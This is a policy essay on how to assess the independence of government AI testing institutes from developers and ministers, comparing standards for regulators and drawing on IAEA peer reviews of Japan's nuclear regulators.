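# Judging the independence of AI testing bodies without an international standard

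## What AI testing bodies do and why their independence needs a measure

An AI testing body is an organisation that evaluates AI models built by other organisations. Its staff give a model tasks and record how well it does, for instance whether it can find exploitable flaws in software or supply knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. They may also try to get past the developer's safeguards. Some testing bodies are companies or charities, while others belong to governments and are generally called AI institutes.

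The UK's AI Security Institute, the best known of the government bodies, tests many leading models before the public can use them. Developers give its staff access to the unreleased models voluntarily, and may legally refuse or withdraw it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way.

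Suppose the institute reports that a forthcoming model is no more dangerous than the last one, and an outsider, such as a member of parliament or a hospital thinking of buying the model, wants to know whether to believe it. The outsider cannot repeat the test because the model is not yet public. They know that the developer could have refused access and might refuse it next time. They may also know that the institute is part of a government department with its own plans for the AI industry. These facts don't make the finding wrong, but they give the outsider a reason to ask who could have pressured the testers and how anyone would find out.

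Events in autumn 2026 showed how easily a testing body can lose access to models. In late September Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to hold new models back from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic was declining to submit a model for the second time in a month. The administration then dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters item based on a report in the Telegraph. The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. Nobody in these reports complained about the quality of the institute's work, and the pressure came from a foreign government as well as from the companies.

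### The institutes and their network

Britain and the United States both announced AI testing institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The British one, the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

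The British and American testing bodies were both originally called the "AI Safety Institute". The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. A few months later, the US Commerce Department renamed its own body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Robertson's *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* described this as a change of focus as well as name. By October 2026, the American body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

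The remits have changed along with the names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. The centre is also meant to serve as industry's main point of contact in the US government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Britain's AI Security Institute has no such promotional role, but it also avoids rule-making. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its staff wrote that they were not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

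Other governments set up similar bodies, and in November 2024 they formed a network in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations" that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network, too, dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

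### Capture, independence and impartiality

A public body is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. The idea comes from the economics of regulation, where George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain the regulation that suits them. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on an industry for information, colleagues or their next job can come to see problems as the industry does, and may not notice the change.

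An AI institute oversees developers only in a loose sense, since it has no legal hold on them, but they could still capture it. Access is the most obvious route, and money is another that is harder to judge. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give CAISSI more funds and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The request may be entirely public-spirited, since an underfunded tester can't do its job well, but it also means a company is lobbying for the budget of the body that tests its products. This doesn't prove capture, but an outsider would want to know what keeps the lobbying from affecting the test results.

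*Independence from developers* means that a testing body can choose its tests, reach its conclusions and publish them without a developer being able to block or punish it. The fullest recent account of what this requires is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It covers outside evaluators who work from within AI companies. Under its terms, they should not belong to a leading developer, have other significant business with one, or take payment that depends on their findings. They should also have protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

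A government institute meets the conditions on ownership and payment almost automatically, but the condition on retaliation is harder to meet. The easiest way for a developer to retaliate is to withhold its next model, and under a voluntary agreement it may do that without giving a reason.

*Independence from ministers* means that the government of the day cannot suppress or alter findings for political reasons. (The term covers presidents and their appointees as well.) The line is difficult to draw, because elected politicians may quite properly set a public body's budget and priorities. CAISSI's recent history shows where it starts to blur:

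- In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of getting it. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, as ABC News reported.
- In June administration officials told the centre to pause public reports of its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect. This comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal.
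- In October came news of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed it to the news site The Information.
- In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

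Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and none of the reports contains an allegation that anyone changed a test result. Some people argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. It could use the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. But an institute that has stopped publishing on instructions from above has lost some independence from ministers, however good its relations with developers. The two kinds of independence can also fail together. Critics of the White House arrangement fear that officials might soften findings in deference to the technology industry, which would give developers influence through politicians.

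Calling a testing body "independent" does not establish that it is. The Associated Press story calls CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department" and, in the same sentence, describes its informal reporting line to the White House.

Impartiality is narrower than independence. It means objectivity in a particular piece of work, and it depends mostly on method. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends several practices that make it harder for anyone to bias a test. Testers should divide their questions into separate sets, adjust their prompts and settings on one set, and keep another (typically 20 to 30 per cent of the questions) unseen until the final run. They should also check automatic grading against human judgement and keep full logs. The network also considers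 preregistration good practice, meaning that testers agree on their approach and objectives before they collect any data.

A team inside a ministry, with no institutional independence, could follow all of these steps and produce a fair test. A charity independent of any company or government could still publish a lopsided comparison in good faith if it spent three weeks on one model and an afternoon on its rival, because a model's score depends heavily on how much effort testers put into finding prompts that bring out its abilities.

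CAISI's work on Chinese models shows that a tester can be independent of a developer and still face doubts about its impartiality. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The centre did not need Z.ai's permission and has no future access to protect, which makes it about as independent of the developer as a tester can be. But its remit includes helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards, so a reader in a third country could reasonably wonder whether it would test a Chinese model even-handedly. This is not evidence that the assessment was unfair, but the reader would have to examine the method to judge whether it was fair.

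### What a benchmark adds to peer review

One way to assess a public body's independence is peer review, in which officials or experts from other countries visit and evaluate it. Here, a benchmark is a written set of criteria that reviewers use to judge the body's independence, though AI researchers also use the word for a standard test of a model's abilities. Reviewers of nuclear regulators and bank supervisors both make visits and use written criteria.

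The visits alone would be useful, but unless panels asked the same questions, nobody could use their findings to compare institutes or track improvement. A panel visiting Washington might be influenced by news coverage and ask mostly about publication and the White House. Another visiting London might ask mostly about access and about staff who used to work for developers. Both could write sensible reports without giving anyone a way to tell which institute is more independent. If people with other interests returned five years later, their visit would not show whether anything had improved.

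A benchmark sets the questions in advance and, if well drafted, also specifies what evidence should be used to answer them. For example, an official's assurance that developers cannot influence a published finding is weak evidence. The text of the access agreement is better evidence, as is a record of who saw the draft report and what changed afterwards. Using the same questions and the same kinds of evidence makes findings comparable across institutes, or for one institute over time.

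The remaining advantage is political and may matter most. If reviewers conclude that ministers should not be able to halt publication of test results, the host government can currently reply, with some justification, that this is a foreign opinion about how to run a department. If that government had already accepted a written criterion on publication, the argument would be about whether the facts meet it. This only works if everyone can read the criteria, because outsiders cannot hold anyone to terms they have not seen. The White House, for example, finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month.

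When outsiders can rerun a test, they can largely judge a finding on the evidence, regardless of who produced it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) leans towards this approach, calling for verifiable evidence over institutional faith. But outsiders cannot rerun tests on an unreleased model, and some of the material has to stay secret even after release. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) recounts a paper by the Canadian institute on what evaluators should share. That paper argued for openness about the purpose and method of a test but accepted that testers must withhold sensitive data on chemical, biological and cyber dangers. Outsiders can therefore check least where the danger is greatest, and there they have to rely on the tester's standing.

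A better objection is that written criteria can assess an institute's formal rules more easily than its staff's habits. An institute's legal charter could fully protect its independence even though its staff have learned not to annoy their largest supplier of models. This is a reason to ask for evidence of conduct as well as of legal rules, and to place only limited confidence in a good score.

### The gap as of December 2026

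Domestic ethics rules already apply to the institutes' staff. The Civil Service Code requires British officials to act with objectivity and impartiality, and American criminal law bars federal employees from taking part in official matters in which they have a financial interest. Such rules differ from country to country and govern the conduct of individuals. They have little bearing on whether an institute can survive a dispute with a developer or publish over a minister's objection.

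In July 2026 the international network completed its first agreed guidance, the document on automated evaluation described above, which is meant for third-party evaluators. It covers choosing tests, designing prompts, keeping records and finding errors. It contains no criteria for testers' independence, funding or conflicts of interest. It lists omitted subjects that might be taken up later, including tests of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps a human user, but independence is not among them. The AI Security Institute says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

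Private groups have gone further. The AI Evaluator Forum letter of September 2026 points to an existing standard, AEF-1, which some evaluators have begun to use. But the letter's signatories, who signed as individuals, wrote that conditions of this kind still need to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". Their demands are addressed to companies, and governments have not promised to follow them.

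Judging by the network's own guidance, as of December 2026 an AI institute may be subject to domestic rules on conflicts of interest, but the network's ten members have no shared criteria for judging whether it is independent of developers or ministers. The omission is probably deliberate. The members described themselves from the start as technical organisations, and since 2025 they have narrowed their common work to measurement, which the United States, the European Union and Kenya can agree on without discussing how any of them runs its institute.

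## Deciding whether a voluntary tester counts as a regulator

Nuclear and banking experts wrote the existing requirements for independence with regulators in mind. The members of the international network called themselves technical organisations, which makes those requirements less directly applicable to them. If an AI institute were a regulator, a reviewer could use the requirements with few changes. Otherwise, the reviewer has to explain why a body with no power to give orders should have to meet them.

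### What makes a body a regulator

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards for nuclear power. Its guide *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* defines a "regulatory body" as an authority, or a system of authorities, to which a government has given legal authority over the regulatory process. The agency's safety glossary has a nearly identical definition that expressly includes issuing authorisations. The guide defines a licence as a legal document that allows its holder to create an installation and carry out specified activities. A nuclear regulator's main decision therefore has legal force, because nobody may build a reactor without a licence.

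The Basel Committee (2024), a group of central banks and bank supervisors, publishes Core Principles that set out the powers supervisors should have. In the first principle, the Committee calls for laws that let each supervisor authorise banks, oversee them continuously, deal with breaches of the law and take corrective action promptly. The detailed criteria add full access to a bank's board, staff and records, and sanctions up to revoking the bank's licence. Independence comes only in the second principle, which presupposes these powers.

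The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a broader account that covers all industries. Its 2014 principles on the governance of regulators describe them as bodies with statutory authority to use legal tools, which impose obligations through functions such as licensing, inspection and enforcement.

These definitions come from different fields but share four tests:

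- The body has a legal mandate, so that a law and not just a minister's decision gives it the job.
- It can obtain information from companies whether or not they want to provide it.
- It can make decisions that bind those companies, such as refusing a licence or ordering a change.
- It can punish companies that disobey.

The nuclear definition mentions only legal authority and authorisations, but in practice a nuclear regulator can also use licensing to obtain information, because a company that won't share its safety analysis doesn't get a licence.

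Whether a tester counts as a regulator depends on what the law allows it to do, not on whether it is independent. The OECD counts "ministerial" regulators alongside legally independent ones. In its member countries, 87 per cent of energy regulators are independent, but only half of air transport regulators are. The AI Security Institute's place inside a British government department therefore doesn't stop it from being a regulator.

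### How seven bodies fare

The table applies the tests as of late 2026. For Japan, Singapore and Canada, it describes the institutes as their governments set them up in 2024.

| Body | Legal basis | Host | Is access voluntary? | Power to bind or punish developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute; ministers created it in 2023 | A government department (Science, Innovation and Technology, by the institute's own description) | Yes | None |
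| US CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | No founding statute; it grew out of a 2023 executive order | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Yes, under agreements with individual developers | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | No founding statute; government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Yes | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | No founding statute; government designation | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Yes | None |
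| South Korea AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Yes, for the institute's own tests | None of its own; the science ministry can order corrections and impose fines |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | No founding statute; government decision | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Yes | None |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act | European Commission | No; the Commission can demand documents and access to general-purpose models | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

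Only the EU AI Office passes all four tests, though the powers legally belong to the Commission, which acts through the office. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. It is too early to judge how willingly the office will use these powers.

South Korea's institute has a basis in law but tests by agreement, while the science ministry can investigate companies, order corrections and levy fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The IAEA's phrase "a system of authorities" fits this arrangement fairly well, so a reviewer could treat the ministry and institute together as one regulator, even though the institute alone would not meet most of the criteria.

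The British position is clear for now. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, states that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator". Two of the ten gaps the committee listed in the country's framework for AI safety are the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment.

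That could change soon. Ministers promised in October to explore stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Days later, according to Smith's comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Even if the clause becomes law, the institute need not be the body that uses the power.

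Some US officials had likened the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in the Federal Register, ruled that out. It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a highly capable model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, while NIST is only consulted on the scheme's design.

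CAISI gets its own access through agreements with developers. It reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose binding duties on developers, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but CAISI doesn't enforce them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

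An institute without a founding statute is also exposed to its own government. According to the Reuters item on the American centre's staff, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre in spring 2026, and he didn't need Congress to change a law first.

### The case against using regulator standards

Most AI institutes, then, are not regulators. There is a respectable argument that standards for regulators therefore don't apply to them. According to the OECD's 2014 principles, how regulators make decisions matters because they control other people through legal powers. If independence is meant to prevent the misuse of such powers, a body without them needs less independence. A bank that loses its licence has to close, but a developer that receives an alarming report from the AI Security Institute can still release its model.

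A reviewer who applied the Basel powers to the British and American institutes would fail both immediately and learn nothing about how they differ. The governments might also take the failure as advice to let testers ban models. They may have good reasons not to, since scientists who measure a danger have no special authority to decide how much of it the public should bear. The Commons committee wants much stronger law, but it holds that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

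A tester can benefit from having no power to punish. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots on behalf of the aviation regulator, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Developers may likewise show more of a model's weaknesses to testers who can't fine them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow. A move towards enforcement could well make developers less candid with it.

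Parts of a regulator standard would therefore fit poorly, but that doesn't mean an institute can do without independence, which guards against more than the misuse of power. Pilots confide in NASA partly because it is separate from the regulator. Air accident investigators are a closer comparison to a testing institute. The US National Transportation Safety Board can't ground an aircraft or rewrite a safety rule, and its recommendations aren't binding. Congress still took it out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's own regulators. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which contains the international rules on accident investigation, also requires investigators to be independent in how they conduct an inquiry.

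Governments have already agreed to written independence requirements for accident investigators, who don't regulate. But unlike AI institutes, accident investigators can compel companies to hand over evidence, which limits the comparison.

### Reliance and the price of voluntary access

Supporters of a wider standard focus on the people who rely on a finding, regardless of the tester's powers. If a hospital buys a model because government testers found it hard to misuse, pressure on those testers could harm the hospital's patients, even though the testers couldn't have banned the model.

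As stated, the principle is too broad. People rely on restaurant critics and university researchers without an international panel inspecting their independence. A sensible version would apply where the people using a finding face serious consequences and can neither check it nor get another one elsewhere. Tests of unreleased models usually meet these conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims for AI systems still rest entirely on developers' own evaluations or on assessors whom developers choose. Government institutes do test some models, so "entirely" is too strong, but outsiders do have few alternatives.

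Voluntary access then adds a weakness that regulators mostly don't share. It gives the developer several decisions that affect the result:

- whether to offer the model at all, and how long before release
- whether testers see a version without its usual safeguards, which can reveal abilities that the public version hides
- what confidentiality terms to insist on before handing anything over
- whether to come back with the next model

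Suppose testers find, a week before launch, that a model can help an amateur with a dangerous step in making a pathogen. They want another month to find out how serious this is. A bank supervisor with a comparable worry could demand more records and stop the bank from going ahead, but the testers can only ask. If the developer refuses, they must choose between reporting an uncertain result and reporting nothing. Even if nobody threatens them, they know that an embarrassing report may shorten their time with the next model.

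The crucial difference between a licensing authority and a voluntary tester is who is harmed when a company refuses to cooperate. A company that withholds evidence from a licensing authority gets no licence, whereas a voluntary tester has nothing to test if a developer withholds its model. The Commons committee noted that voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

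According to the Cabinet Office announcement, the British minister for AI confirmed that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models again after the interruption in autumn 2026, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Britain therefore had to negotiate with the companies and a foreign government before its testers could resume their work.

Regulators depend on companies too, for technical knowledge and recruits, and economists developed the theory of capture by studying regulators that had full legal powers. Voluntary testers also have some leverage. Developers that cooperate get expert scrutiny and the goodwill of ministers who might otherwise legislate, and a company that refused while its rivals cooperated would attract unwelcome attention. It is not known whether dependence on access has ever softened a published finding, and this would be hard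 to detect because a softened finding looks much like a cautious one.

Still, a regulator that has fallen out with a company can use its legal power to go on inspecting it, while a voluntary tester may have to stop. A reviewer who applied a regulator standard unchanged could miss the effects of this difference, because its drafters assumed a legal right of access. The reviewer would record that the institute lacks the power to obtain information, but might never ask how this affects its behaviour, for example whether its staff have a plan for publishing after a company refuses access.

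### When governments rely on a voluntary test

The view that testers need less independence than regulators is weakest where a government relies on their results, as it does under the June 2026 order, for example. Developers choose whether to submit a model, and officials then measure its hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. The NSA director can then designate it a "covered frontier model". Designation puts no duty on the developer, but it determines which models the government asks to see early. The order also directs officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models for their own defence, although these organisations can't inspect the classified test.

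The Federation of American Scientists criticised this design in October because the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess models while government agencies kept the final decision. The centres would have no power over developers, but the Federation stresses that they take no money from developers, so it evidently thinks independence matters for a body whose findings someone else will act on. The proposal addresses only their independence from developers. The centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and could be reluctant to contradict their main customer.

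Governments can also rely on voluntary tests in place of rules. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will hire their own auditors, and there is no regulator to step in if the accord fails. Before the deadlines were set, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. They wanted audits to be mandatory and independent.

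California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies less heavily on outside evaluators. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model for catastrophic risks, but the model's release doesn't depend on what the evaluators found. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to matter well beyond the state. If readers of these disclosures are reassured by the mention of an outside evaluator, they will need some way to tell whether that evaluator is independent of the developer.

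Reliance on a test is heaviest when it supports a binding order. If the South Korean ministry ordered a correction based on its institute's findings, the developer would have good reason to ask whether officials had pressured the testers. In such a case, independence protects companies as well as the public. Nuclear regulators may take technical advice from outside bodies, but the IAEA already requires arrangements to keep those advisers free of conflicts of interest, even though they have no regulatory powers.

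### The reviewer's choice

A reviewer preparing to visit an AI institute could use a regulator standard, a tester standard, or criteria from both, depending on what the institute does.

A regulator standard has long been used and covers pressure from ministers well. It suits the EU AI Office, but the British or Canadian institute would fail several of its criteria for lacking powers the institute was never meant to have. The standard would also miss the effects of voluntary access.

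The standards for laboratories and auditors are closer to the daily work of an AI institute, and a reviewer could use them without treating the institute as a regulator. But they were written mainly with commercial relations between a tester and its clients in mind. A minister who can stop publication, or a foreign government that can ask companies to hold back their models, poses a different kind of threat to the institute's independence.

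Selecting criteria by function takes more preparation. The reviewer would first list what the body does and who acts on its findings, then choose criteria for each activity. For CAISI, the reviewer would apply tester criteria to the evaluations. Because the centre also represents American interests abroad, the reviewer would add a question from regulator standards about separating safety work from promotion. In South Korea, the reviewer would examine the institute as a tester and the ministry as a regulator, and then look at what passes between them. For the EU AI Office, the reviewer would apply both sets of criteria in full.

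This approach would also cope better with changes in the law. Senators have discussed letting the US commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Their draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A separate bill would require developers to take part in evaluations run by the Energy Department, according to the law firm King & Spalding. If any of this passes, an American tester could acquire a regulator's functions within a single session of Congress, and a reviewer who had settled on one label would have to redo the classification.

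The drawback is that whoever chooses the criteria can influence the verdict. A government could describe its institute as a research group and ask for the least strict criteria. Selecting by function is the best of the three options only if reviewers agree in advance which activities trigger which criteria, and ask every institute the same questions about access and publication, whatever it calls itself.

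## How nuclear reviewers judge effective independence

Reviewers of nuclear regulators work mainly from two texts. One is a treaty that binds every country that has joined it but has only two sentences on the regulator's standing. The other is a safety standard that is much more detailed and mostly voluntary.

### The treaty and the safety standard

Article 8 of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), adopted eight years after the Chernobyl accident, commits each country to giving its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It also calls for "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article doesn't use the word "independence". Because the separation applies to functions, a government could claim to comply while housing the regulator and the promoters in the same ministry,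 as Japan did for a decade.

The treaty contains no penalty for a country whose regulator lacks independence, and its drafters called it an "incentive Convention". At least every three years, governments report on how they have carried out their treaty obligations and question one another's reports. Their debates are confidential, and every government must agree to the public summary.

The safety standard is GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1), which the IAEA issued in 2016. Two of its 36 requirements deal with independence. Requirement 4 is addressed to governments. They must ensure that the regulator is "effectively independent" in its decisions about safety, and that it is functionally separate from anyone whose duties or interests could unduly influence it. The supporting paragraphs add several conditions:

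- The regulator needs enough legal authority, staff and money to do its job.
- It must be free from undue pressure, including pressure from changes in politics or the economy and from other government departments.
- It must be able to give the government independent advice on safety.
- The government may not give it other duties that conflict with regulating safety.

Under Requirement 17, the regulator must not compromise its own independence in the way it works. It must resolve conflicts of interest and take special care when recruiting from the companies it regulates. It must also act against serious radiation risks, whatever the cost to the company.

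The drafters used the word "effectively" because they accepted that no regulator is entirely separate from the rest of government. A regulator may belong to a ministry and get its budget from politicians, as long as they don't distort its safety decisions.

GSR Part 1 is binding on the IAEA in its own operations and on countries in projects that the agency assists. Otherwise, countries choose whether to follow it. The European Union legally requires its members to ensure that their nuclear regulators are effectively independent and to invite an international peer review at least every ten years. A group of countries can therefore make a voluntary standard binding on themselves by writing it into their own law, without a new worldwide treaty.

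The IAEA's *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003), usually known as INSAG-17, sets out the reasoning of the agency's advisory group of senior safety experts. The group was concerned more with how a regulator reaches its decisions than with where it sits in government. It wanted countries to put the basic principles into law and then follow them up with systematic quality management inside the regulator. Both are necessary because a law that stops a minister from overruling an inspector can't stop the inspector from guessing what the minister wants. Written reasons and a second technical opinion make such guessing easier to detect.

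### How a mission works

Since 2006, the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) has sent teams of foreign regulators to examine a country's own regulator. The agency can't send a team without an invitation. Japan asked for its second mission in December 2013 and received it in January 2016.

The host and the agency first agree what the team will cover. Japan left out medical and transport uses of radiation and the regulator's current work at the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant, although the team watched inspectors there. The host then assesses itself against the IAEA's standards, describing its own independence before anyone else does, and sends the answers to the team with supporting documents. The commissioners of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) discussed their self-assessment at meetings in October 2015 before submitting it.

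The 2016 team had several IAEA staff and 19 senior regulators from 17 countries. Over 12 days they interviewed the NRA's commissioners and staff and met officials from other ministries. They also met electricity companies and visited nuclear sites to see NRA inspectors at work.

Reviewers label their findings. A *recommendation* means that the host doesn't fully meet an IAEA requirement. A *suggestion* proposes an improvement where the host hasn't clearly failed to meet one, and a *good practice* is something other countries might copy. The report prints the relevant passage of the standard above each finding, so a host that disagrees has to argue about the facts or the meaning of the text rather than the reviewers' personal preferences.

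Governments can keep the final report confidential, but Japan published the one it received in April 2016. The last step is a shorter visit to check progress. Under the agency's guidelines, this should take place two to four years after the main mission, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's *Finishing Mission in Japan, IAEA’s IRRS Points Out Importance of NRA’s Communicating*.

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the report of an earlier mission, described the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and warned readers not to compare the number of findings between countries. This seems sensible, since a team that looks harder will usually find more. Readers can still compare what teams wrote on the same subject. For example, the report on Britain (IAEA, 2024) and the 2016 report on Japan both have a section on establishing the regulator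 and its independence, with the same heading and number.

Before writing that section, reviewers have to turn general phrases such as "functional separation" into questions they can answer. The table gives example questions and the evidence the 2016 team had for each.

| Subject | A reviewer's question | Evidence in Japan in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Does the regulator belong to a ministry that promotes nuclear power? | By law the NRA is an external bureau of the Environment Ministry. The energy ministry has no part in its permits or inspections. |
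| Money | Can a promoter of nuclear power cut the regulator's budget? | The NRA sends its budget proposal to the Finance Ministry. Promoting ministries have no role in approving it. |
| Leadership | Who chooses the people at the top? | The prime minister appoints the commissioners with parliament's consent. |
| Careers | Could an official's next job depend on pleasing a promoter? | After a five-year transition, staff may not transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear power. |
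| Conduct | Has the regulator made decisions that a promoter disliked? | The NRA reviewed applications to restart reactors strictly. It also told the science ministry to find a new operator for the Monju reactor. |

Most of this evidence concerns legal and organisational arrangements, which a reviewer can check from documents in a few days. Only the last row concerns behaviour, and it is the most persuasive because any public body would find it awkward to tell a ministry to replace the operator of the ministry's own prototype reactor.

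### The Japanese case

In 2007, the IAEA reviewed the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* says the government set up NISA in 2001 within the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which planned the country's energy supply. That agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), whose duties included promoting nuclear power. One minister was therefore responsible for both nuclear promotion and safety.

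The 2007 team described this accurately but still concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, which the standard of the time required it to be. The team reached this conclusion mainly because the law obliged the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. It made only a suggestion, that Japan could reflect NISA's independence more clearly in legislation.

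The team was more critical of the division of labour between Japan's safety bodies. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote guides that NISA used to judge licence applications and also checked NISA's work. The team found the responsibilities "intertwined" and issued a recommendation to clarify them. It also advised NISA to keep its relations with industry frank and open, yet formal.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. The IAEA sent experts to Japan within months and called for a more independent regulator. According to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011), the government was planning by June to take NISA out of METI, which had strong influence over it in practice. NISA's place in the ministry was the same as in 2007.

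Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, which in July 2012 called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that the industry had captured the regulators and used its greater knowledge to delay or weaken new rules. In one example, regulators told power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of electricity, which disabled the plant's cooling systems in 2011, and then asked the companies to help write the justification.

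The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. When the IAEA returned in 2016, its team called the quick creation of an independent regulator a good practice and wrote that the NRA's openness and some of its actions suggested independence in fact as well as in law. But the team also made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, by the NRA's count. One was that the government should change the law to allow more effective inspections. Nuclear Engineering International reported that by the follow-up in January 2020, inspectors could enter nuclear sites unannounced at any time.

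The IAEA carried out a third full mission in early 2026 and sent its report that May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Japan had already told the IAEA's board that the reviewers had observed "a highly independent regulator" (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026).

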